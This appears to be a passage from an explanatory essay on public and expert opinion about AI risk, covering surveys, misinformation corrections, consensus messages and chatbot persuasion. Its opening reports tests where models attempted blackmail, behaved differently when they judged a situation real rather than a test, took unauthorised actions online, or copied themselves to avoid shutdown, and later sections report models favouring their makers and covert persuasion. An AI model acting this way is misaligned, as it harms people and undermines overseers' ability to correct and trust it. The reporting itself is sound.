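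The lack of real cases would be more reassuring if many companies had given AI agents this much access and this little supervision. Agents have since misbehaved on the real internet, though not by blackmailing anyone. Scientific American reports that the UK AI Security Institute found agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorised actions online while trying to complete a cybersecurity challenge. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* attributes recent incidents to the way language models generate plausible plans that may ignore human norms. That would make the incidents a problem of unreliable software, which can also do serious damage.

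Scientists have made more careful criticisms. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, and asks researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid describing models as if they had minds. Anthropic's tests did include a control condition, but its report freely describes models as calculating and choosing harm. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial tests but calls for ways to compare their prompts with those businesses use, which would help show how far the results apply to daily work.

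The models may also have been acting out a role. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil because that is how AIs are* reports that Anthropic later found Claude slightly more likely to attempt blackmail when it had a fictional name. An earlier result suggests otherwise. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. They warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its answer.

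Whether an AI system is role-playing matters more for explaining its behaviour than for judging the danger. As The Next Web (2026) points out, the person who receives the threat suffers the same harm either way. Mitchell, who doubts that AI systems want to survive, told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

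Critics also question Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, and Quanta Magazine suggests that frightening stories are good advertising. That is a fair reason for caution, but Anthropic published the code for these tests so that other researchers could repeat them.

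The figures also go out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic said it had fixed the behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). The 96 per cent figure comes from an older Claude model, so it is a mistake to quote it as a fact about current ones. However, success on a known type of test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in untested situations.

### The gap between experts and the public

AI experts are, on average, much less worried than the public. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) compares answers from more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI:

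| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public may both be right about how AI will affect them. An AI researcher with rare skills will probably benefit from the growth of AI, and an illustrator may well lose work. The experts were as worried as the public about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information, so they were not less worried about every risk.

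Brauner and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios for the next ten years. On scales from −100 to +100, the experts gave lower average ratings than the public for risk (19 against 35) and higher ones for benefit (15 against −5). They also rated the scenarios as more likely overall (25 against 13). The main exceptions included the destruction of humanity and the loss of human control over AI, which the experts considered much less likely than the public did. But the experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to favour certain groups.

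The study by Brauner and colleagues is weak evidence about experts in general. They recruited their 119 experts through personal contacts, published email addresses and recommendations, and 11 of the experts claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Only about 25 experts would have rated each scenario, so the average for any one scenario, such as the destruction of humanity, could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

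Even a precise measure of the gap between public and expert opinion would show how wrong the public is only if the average expert were right, and experts disagree with one another. Hinton and Mitchell have both spent decades working on AI but reach opposite conclusions about whether a capable system would try to preserve itself. A layperson who agrees with Hinton may be far from the expert average without having misunderstood anything.

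The average also depends on who counts as an expert. In Pew's survey, 47 per cent of the experts were more excited than concerned, including 53 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 42 per cent. People who build AI also have no special knowledge of some of its effects, such as what happens to a town when its main employer automates.

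Some experts have interests that the public doesn't share. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public. Among the researchers and developers, 31 per cent said companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help practitioners' careers. The participants were volunteers, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

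A gap between public and expert opinion is better evidence that the public is wrong when the question has a checkable answer and experts agree on it, as they do on whether ChatGPT looks up its replies in a database. On extinction, where experts disagree, their lower average estimate of the risk is a reason for a worried person to look at their arguments, but it can't show that the person is mistaken.

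### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics worry more that extinction warnings will distract the public from biased software and lost jobs than that the warnings are false. Hoes and Gilardi tested for this distraction in 2024 with three online experiments on 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with some in Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none.

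People who had read about existential risks rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe on a five-point scale. There was no consistent sign that they worried less about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such fall, and people in all its groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

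The experiments tested what people think after reading a few headlines, which is only part of the worry about distraction. A person can become more concerned about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time and a research funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore considers the effect on institutions an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews evidence that attention to current harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown as discussion of extinction increased. That makes serious distraction less likely, though nobody knows how much attention current harms would have received without that discussion.

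### Whether they move people to act

Some campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously complain that warnings about it achieve too little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

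Public opinion in autumn 2026 fits only part of this argument. Seventy-three per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, so most people do not refuse to consider the subject. But expressing concern takes little effort, and most of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition about AI never did. Data centres, which affect people's bills and neighbourhoods, caused trouble for candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms, as one would expect if nearby problems mobilise people more.

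None of this directly tests the claim about mobilisation. Researchers would need to send different warnings to randomly chosen groups and count how many people then contacted a legislator or gave money.

To mobilise people, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that these stories can make people overestimate how common such deaths are. Such a campaign might win support for a good law and still leave the public with a false idea of the risk.

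### Trust in AI scientists

Few people can rerun a safety test or assess an argument about subgoals, so most have to decide whom to believe. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* makes the same point about science in general, since the public seldom sees the data and code behind a finding. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, measured this trust with the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys of random samples of American adults. The scores run from 1 to 5, and higher ones are more favourable:

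| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists fared better on competence than on trustworthiness. Many people apparently think they know what they are doing but are less sure they can be trusted. They scored lowest on unintended consequences, and their overall ratings did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025. The questions did not distinguish scientists at AI companies from independent ones, so distrust of the industry may also lower trust in a university researcher who criticises it.

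Distrust of AI scientists was not very partisan. In 2025, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points on AI scientists, compared with 0.85 on scientists in general that year and 1.32 on climate scientists in 2023. Democrats have since become clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, so the gap may have changed.

Climate scientists broadly agree with one another, which makes a consensus message possible. AI experts disagree about extinction, so a layperson who trusts them still has to choose which ones to believe. Even then, expertise alone is an imperfect guide. In a London lecture in July 2025, Hinton said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by Apollo Research in which the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Hinton, however, said he had relied on a paragraph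 in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. His listeners would have needed the record of Apollo's test to learn about the instruction.

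## What corrections, expert consensus and chatbots change

Suppose one of Hinton's listeners later learns that the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. She may stop believing that the model copied itself just to survive. But her attitude to AI, meaning how favourably she sees it, may not change because she still worries about her job. Her policy preference, or what she wants the government to do, may not change either. Attitudes and policy preferences are harder to change than a single belief because they rest on many beliefs and on values. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use, noise and effect on electricity bills still has two reasons left after learning that the water figure was wrong.

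### Corrections and the backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some corrections had made false beliefs stronger. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that American forces had found them. The finding became known as the backfire effect and suggested that correcting people on political subjects could do more harm than good.

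Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They found no backfire effect, even on the kind of polarised issues where they most expected one. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists 15 studies that failed to find the effect, one of them by Nyhan and colleagues. A correction may still occasionally backfire, but fear of a general backfire effect is not a good reason to leave false claims about AI unanswered.

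Nyhan and colleagues also found that a correction can change a belief without changing the attitudes related to it. They showed people fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. Even his supporters ended up with more accurate factual beliefs, but they liked him as much as before.

People may still accept some corrections more readily than others. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. Motivated reasoning may therefore affect how much people change their minds, even if it seldom makes them believe the false claim more strongly.

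Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on scientific subjects. A review by Chan and Albarracin found that attempts to debunk science misinformation failed on average. Butler and colleagues concluded that the corrections do work, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their review in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Neither side argues that corrections generally make matters worse.

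In experiments published in 2021, Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and most of their effects were still apparent more than two weeks later. But arguments over a law can go on for years, and people may keep hearing the false claim, which makes it seem truer. Someone who often hears that every chatbot reply uses a bottle of water may need to hear the correction more than once.

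### Training people to spot misinformation

Fact-checkers correct one claim at a time, while training is supposed to help people judge claims that nobody has checked yet. One kind of training, called inoculation, shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques, often in a short video or an online game. Another kind, media-literacy training, teaches them to check a source or a claim.

Training people to spot misinformation may only make them more suspicious of headlines in general, so many researchers score its effect by subtracting belief in false headlines from belief in true ones. Altay and Pfänder argue in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* that this score still mixes discernment with response bias.

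For example, suppose a very trusting person accepts 93 per cent of true headlines and 69 per cent of false ones, a gap of 24 points. After training, they accept 69 per cent of true headlines and 31 per cent of false ones, a gap of 38 points. The score has risen by 14 points, but d′, the measure of discernment from signal detection theory, is 1.0 both times, so the person has become more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

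Pfänder and Altay (2025) concluded in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, a set of slides from June of that year, that it was "not (yet) clear" whether methods such as media-literacy tips and warning labels help people tell true from false or just make them more sceptical. They are therefore re-analysing the raw data from earlier experiments to measure the two effects separately. The slides list 13 experiments, with 18,654 participants, that tested these and other methods.

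Inoculation has better support, although researchers have disagreed about it too. An early re-analysis of eight studies found that inoculation games did not improve people's ability to tell true news from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues then re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, and found that games and videos did improve this ability, without making people more inclined to answer "false". Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the first re-analysis. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but its co-author Sander van der Linden helped develop inoculation games, so a repeat by outsiders would be useful.

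Media-literacy training may have only small benefits. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with 2,666 German adults. Some learned to investigate a news outlet by reading what other websites say about it, and others learned to search for evidence about a particular claim. Both methods slightly improved discernment, but some of the effects could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, so practice with the test may explain part of the gain.

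### Telling people what experts agree on

A consensus message gives the share of experts who agree on a finding, for example that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. According to the gateway belief model, the main theory of how such messages work, they first raise people's estimate of how many scientists agree. This higher estimate makes people more likely to believe the finding and to worry about it, and those changes increase their support for action.

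*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change (2024)* randomly assigned 10,527 people to read this message, a longer version of it or an unrelated text. The table shows the effect of the 97 per cent message in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
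| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The consensus message's effect on belief in human causes is about a fifth of its effect on estimates of scientific agreement. If a fifth of the effect on belief carried over to policy, support for action would rise by 0.02 standard deviations. The experiment found an increase of that size, but it is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. A single consensus message should therefore help correct beliefs about what scientists think, but it should do very little to win support for a law.

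The message did not backfire among people on the political right or people with little trust in climate scientists. They corrected their estimates more than others, probably because they had started with lower ones. But the participants were not typical of their countries. The researchers recruited them through social media, and about two-thirds had a university degree. On average they already thought 85 per cent of climate scientists agreed, so the message might have a larger effect on people whose initial estimates are lower.

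### Whether a consensus message could work for AI

A consensus message needs a finding that experts agree on and a public that doesn't know they agree. Both conditions may hold for how chatbots work. Experts agree that a language model does not look up prewritten answers in a database, yet 45 per cent of Americans in the Searchlight survey thought ChatGPT did. Telling people that experts agree on this could correct the mistake and make them more careful with a chatbot's answers, though the climate results suggest it would do little to change their views on regulation.

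Experts disagree about human extinction, so no honest consensus message about it is possible. On other questions, even a large majority may not be enough to persuade people. The longer version of the climate message added that 88 per cent of experts consider climate change a crisis, but it was no better than the shorter version at convincing people that climate change is a crisis. One possible reason is that people already had a fairly accurate idea of how many experts thought so. Another is that the 88 per cent figure shows that some experts don't share the view, and earlier studies have found that visible dissent can weaken a consensus message. In Pew's survey of AI experts, 70 per cent were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, a clear majority but well short of 88 per cent.

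Campaigners sometimes use joint statements instead. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures show that some leading experts take the risk seriously, which is useful information for someone who thinks only cranks do. They don't show what share of experts agree, because nobody counted those who refused to sign or never saw the statement. A list of prominent sceptics has the same limitation.

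### Chatbots that answer each person's reasons

A consensus message is the same for everyone, but a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in an experiment published in Science in 2024. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and rated almost all of them as true.

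People who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has changed their minds. The researchers therefore compared these participants with others who had talked to the chatbot about something else. *Just the Facts (2026)*, a follow-up, uses a similar comparison group, whose conversations cover topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. In some versions of the follow-up, people know that the chatbot will try to change their minds, and in others they receive one long message instead of having a conversation.

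Companies and campaigners can make chatbots more persuasive, but this makes them less accurate. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training in persuasion increased a model's effect on opinion by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. If an ordinary conversation moved opinion by 10 points, a 51 per cent increase would make that about 15. Adapting the arguments to each person or using a larger model made less difference.

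The successful methods worked by getting the model to supply a lot of information, and where they made it more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. People who change their minds after talking to such a chatbot may be worse informed than before, even though they have heard more claims that sound like facts. Human opponents may struggle to be as persuasive as AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* compares AI with ordinary people, skilled persuaders and elite debaters, including four world champions.

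### When people think the chatbot is biased

A chatbot can lose some of its influence if people think it favours the other party. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and tried to change their minds in three rounds. Beforehand, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of the message added true facts about Sam Altman's donations and statements, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

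Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. Without a warning, 34 per cent of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22 per cent after the strongest warning. The warning may have weakened the chatbot's effect by somewhat more than 28 per cent, because everybody discussed their mistaken belief and some would have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the chatbot's own effect would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by about a third.

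Participants who read the strongest warning wrote and argued more in the conversation, as people do when they defend their side. The warnings worked on both Democrats and Republicans.

A general warning that AI systems can be biased made no measurable difference in this experiment. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* reports that a brief warning offers some protection. Its second study also tested telling people about the particular chatbot's motives. Warnings have the same drawback as teaching people to distrust the news. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the chatbot was defending the view of most economists, so the warning helped people keep their mistaken beliefs.

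### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had the ordinary version and then, at the end, one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

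| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The open conversation changed a policy preference, which corrections and consensus messages usually don't do. It included direct arguments for or against the policy, while a consensus message supplies one fact that people must connect to a policy themselves. Views on basic income were also easy to change, because few Americans hold firm ones. Velez and colleagues measured the effect right after the conversation, so it may have faded. In a separate test about social media, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks.

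Covert persuasion had little effect partly because 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Those who did see the chatbot's argument changed their views by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. Some noticed that something was wrong, and the covert group was more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

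A company that argued more forcefully might change more minds but would be easier to catch. The result is reassuring about secret instructions slipped into conversations on other subjects, but less so about people who ask a chatbot directly what to think of a policy, since their conversations are closer to the open one. Such conversations are a small share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic count in which about 6 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues.

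### Conversations about rules for AI

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer to testing chatbots on AI policy. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, about one of 12 topics or, in the control group, about travel. Six of the topics, covering 34 of the 65 proposals, were about chatbots themselves. For example, participants said whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations without telling that person, and whether it should cite only scientific research and major news outlets. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

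On the questions about chatbots, people's answers changed by an average of 1.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with 0.9 on questions about taxes, voting and energy. Some of this change is probably random, because people with no real opinion on a question may answer it differently each time. But average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, in which people had studied the questions and discussed them in groups. The control group showed no such pattern.

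Hewitt and colleagues treat this similarity as a sign that the chatbots' influence was mostly healthy, but the comparison is only as reliable as the polls. The poll on chatbots had 393 American participants and took place in 2023 as part of a forum organised by Meta, which makes one of the six models. Its questions were about how chatbots should behave, not about safety testing, legal liability or a halt to development, so the experiment does not show how chatbots affect opinion on the main disputes over AI law.

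### A company's chatbot on regulating the company

A person who asks a chatbot whether the government should regulate AI companies is using a product made by one of them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models are less critical of the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models rated how favourable each answer was.

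Finke and Casper's measure of partiality allows for some stories being less damaging than others and some models being more favorable to everyone. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a company's models average 0.60 on stories about that company and 0.50 on other stories, while impartial models average 0.45 and 0.50. The company's models score 0.10 higher on stories about their maker than on other stories, and the impartial models score 0.05 lower, so the partiality is 0.15. Finke and Casper found about that much for xAI, compared with 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no clear partiality for Google, Meta or Alibaba. At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest models were the least partial.

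One prompt asked whether OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. DeepSeek's model answered no, because an unproven claim by a competitor was not enough. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was especially favourable, so it is not typical, though it may be right. Because a single answer seldom reveals a bias, they needed thousands to detect one.

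The bias can extend to forecasts. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, in a message that mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed its effect on the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed most of their tests on Claude. Neither they nor Finke and Casper determined why the models behave this way. A company could cause the bias unintentionally, for example by training a model on documents its employees wrote.

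Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company. That helps when a model favours its own maker over rivals, but not when all the companies want the same thing. If every model gave equally little support to a costly safety law, comparing their answers would reveal no bias. Models could also share the opposite bias. If they exaggerated the dangers of AI, as critics accuse Anthropic of doing, they would make people more worried than the evidence justifies.

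Detecting a bias that all the models share requires a standard from outside the industry. Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing a chatbot's effect on opinion with that of a deliberative poll, paying particular attention to any difference that benefits the chatbot's maker. For questions about regulating AI companies, someone other than an AI company would have to organise the poll.

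## Whether limited knowledge is a reason to discount public opinion

Some people conclude from the public's poor quiz results that governments should give its opinions little weight when they write laws on AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people know little about AI.
2. People who know little about a subject often support policies that work against their own aims.
3. Experts know more and judge fairly.
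4. Governments should therefore follow experts on AI policy, and not the public.

Most people know little about how AI works. In recent surveys, only about a quarter of respondents could say how a chatbot produces an answer. People know more about how AI behaves, and most know that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong.

Ignorance could also lead people to support policies that don't serve their own aims. A job applicant who wants fair treatment might support a law that requires a manager to sign off on every decision made by hiring software. If managers approve whatever the software suggests, the law will not help her, and she would have done better to support compulsory tests for bias. To find out how common such mistakes are, researchers need to know whether people would support different policies if they knew more.

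### Strong opponents of genetically modified food

The best-known evidence that people can hold strong opinions while knowing little concerns genetically modified food, which most scientists consider as safe to eat as other food. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 501 American adults, who rated their opposition to such food from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme) and said how well they understood it. They also answered 15 true-or-false science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms.

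On average, the strongest opponents scored lowest on the science questions and rated their own understanding highest. People with extreme opposition scored about 8 points lower than people with no opposition, on a scale from −45 to 45. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.2, so differences in knowledge accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in opposition. Many strong opponents must have known more science than many people who had no objection.

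Opponents might have had reasons unrelated to genetics, such as dislike of large seed companies, so Fernbach and colleagues asked a further 537 people for their main reason. Seventy-three per cent gave food safety or health, and the pattern also held among those people. This supports the idea that ignorance can lead people to misjudge what serves their own aims.

The pattern appeared again for gene therapy but not for climate change, where the researchers found no significant link between people's knowledge and how far they departed from the scientific consensus. They suggest that political loyalty outweighed the effect of knowledge. Their scale measured only opposition, from none to extreme, so they could not tell whether extreme enthusiasts were also overconfident.

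### Whether AI shows the same pattern

If ignorance were the main reason people want AI regulated, those who know AI better should want less regulation. Most of the evidence goes against this. A Johns Hopkins University survey of June 2026 found that people who used AI daily, and people with favourable views of it, also wanted more rules. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures from a survey of 1,320 American adults that June and July, grouped by how often they had used AI in the past month:

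| | Never | Once to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Frequent users were far less pessimistic about AI than people who never used it, but almost as likely to want more regulation. The 8-point difference on regulation could be due to chance in groups of this size.

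People can use AI without understanding it, and regular users did no better than others on the Searchlight Institute's question about how ChatGPT works. Lundgren and Tallberg measured knowledge of AI and found that, across their seven countries, people who knew more agreed more strongly that AI needed regulation, even after accounting for age, education, income and how risky they thought AI was. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the demand for rules comes from ignorance.

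Overconfidence is still possible, and it may be more common among AI's supporters than among its opponents. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that included a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the report. Among the highest scorers, 79 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest scorers. High scorers also saw more promise in AI. For example, 91 per cent of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 68 per cent of low scorers.

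People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development (46 per cent), as were low scorers (39 per cent). Some enthusiasts may therefore overrate what they know. But people who work in AI, who presumably know something about it, were even more supportive (52 per cent).

The quiz is also a poor test of knowledge. It gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who is frightened of AI is more likely to give those answers, whether or not they have seen any evidence, so part of the link between high scores and worry comes from the choice of questions.

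A person with little knowledge might also have no real opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center tested this by interviewing 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers on how AI would affect the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 would mean that the first answer gave no clue to the second. The correlation was almost the same, 0.66, for a question about their own behaviour, how often they used AI. Most people who gave an opinion on AI's effects were therefore not answering at random. The 0.64 figure leaves out about one in eight people, probably because they gave no opinion at least once, and the report has no such correlation for the question on regulation.

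### Values and factual mistakes

Opinions can also be stable because they rest on values. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 and measured four "cultural values": individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. In its statistical model, values and personal characteristics influence how much people expect to benefit from AI, and all three influence whether people want AI used, carefully managed or regulated by the government.

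The model accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in support for government regulation when it left out a direct influence from values, and 20 per cent when it included one. Expected benefits mattered a great deal for whether people wanted AI used, but hardly at all for whether they wanted it regulated. If values shape opinions on regulation, telling people about AI's benefits may make them keener to use it without reducing their support for regulation.

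O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values drive attitudes to AI, but they acknowledge that a model in which attitudes to AI drive values could fit the data equally well. Their measure of scepticism about technology also comes close to the attitudes it is supposed to explain, because people counted as sceptical if they agreed, for example, that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". The model left four-fifths of the variation in support for regulation unexplained, and it included education but no test of what people knew about AI.

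*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) raises a similar difficulty, using German telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned AI law. Support for legal rules, however, depended mainly on people's politics and on whether they considered the planned law adequate. The link with perceived adequacy is partly circular, since someone who thinks a law is too weak will naturally say that AI needs legal rules.

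People can have clear values and still apply them to the wrong facts. In the American survey, egalitarians were more likely than others to expect AI to benefit them, although they have usually been wary of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated decisions to treat everyone alike, but point out that AI developers increasingly regard bias as a serious problem. If that explanation is right, some egalitarians support systems that work against equality, as the second premise predicts. They would need to learn the results of bias tests, but would not need to change their values.

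### What experts know and what they stand to gain

Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they aren't necessarily impartial. Many AI researchers work for companies that the law would regulate, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite research on other technologies in which specialists were especially tolerant of risks from their own field. Experts can also have an interest in raising alarm. A safety researcher will find it easier to raise money if people consider AI dangerous, and a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

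To look for self-interest, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared the public with 425 students who had just finished a master's-level AI course, most of whom already worked in computing. The students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale. They were more positive about two applications with large commercial prospects, self-driving cars (by 1.29 points) and the automation of work (by 0.76). But they were slightly less positive about recommendation systems, which earn technology companies a lot of money. The students were also younger, richer, more often male and less sceptical about technology than the public, and these differences could explain much of their optimism. The evidence for self-interest is therefore mixed, and students may have less at stake than the head of an AI company.

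Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, found that scientists in the United States who publish on AI perceived about as much risk from it as the public did, but more benefit. Experts in Pew's later survey were less concerned about AI overall than the public, although the two surveys asked different questions.

Bao also asked scientists which groups should have a say in regulation. Those who had read social science research on AI were more likely to want to include citizens, users and civic groups. So not all of the experts who are supposed to make policy in place of the public want to do so.

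The choice between following experts and following the public may matter less than the argument suggests when deciding whether to regulate AI at all. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* cites an earlier study in which American voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, though voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more serious. In the 2021 survey, the students and the public supported government regulation almost equally on average. The students supported regulating autonomous weapons and crime-prediction software much more strongly than the public did, so a government that followed the students' views would be stricter in those areas.

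### Technical questions and acceptable risk

Experts' opinions deserve the most weight on questions such as whether a test can detect a dangerous ability, how often a system fails, or whether a company could evade a rule by training its model abroad. But knowing the answers does not settle how much risk people should accept or who should bear it.

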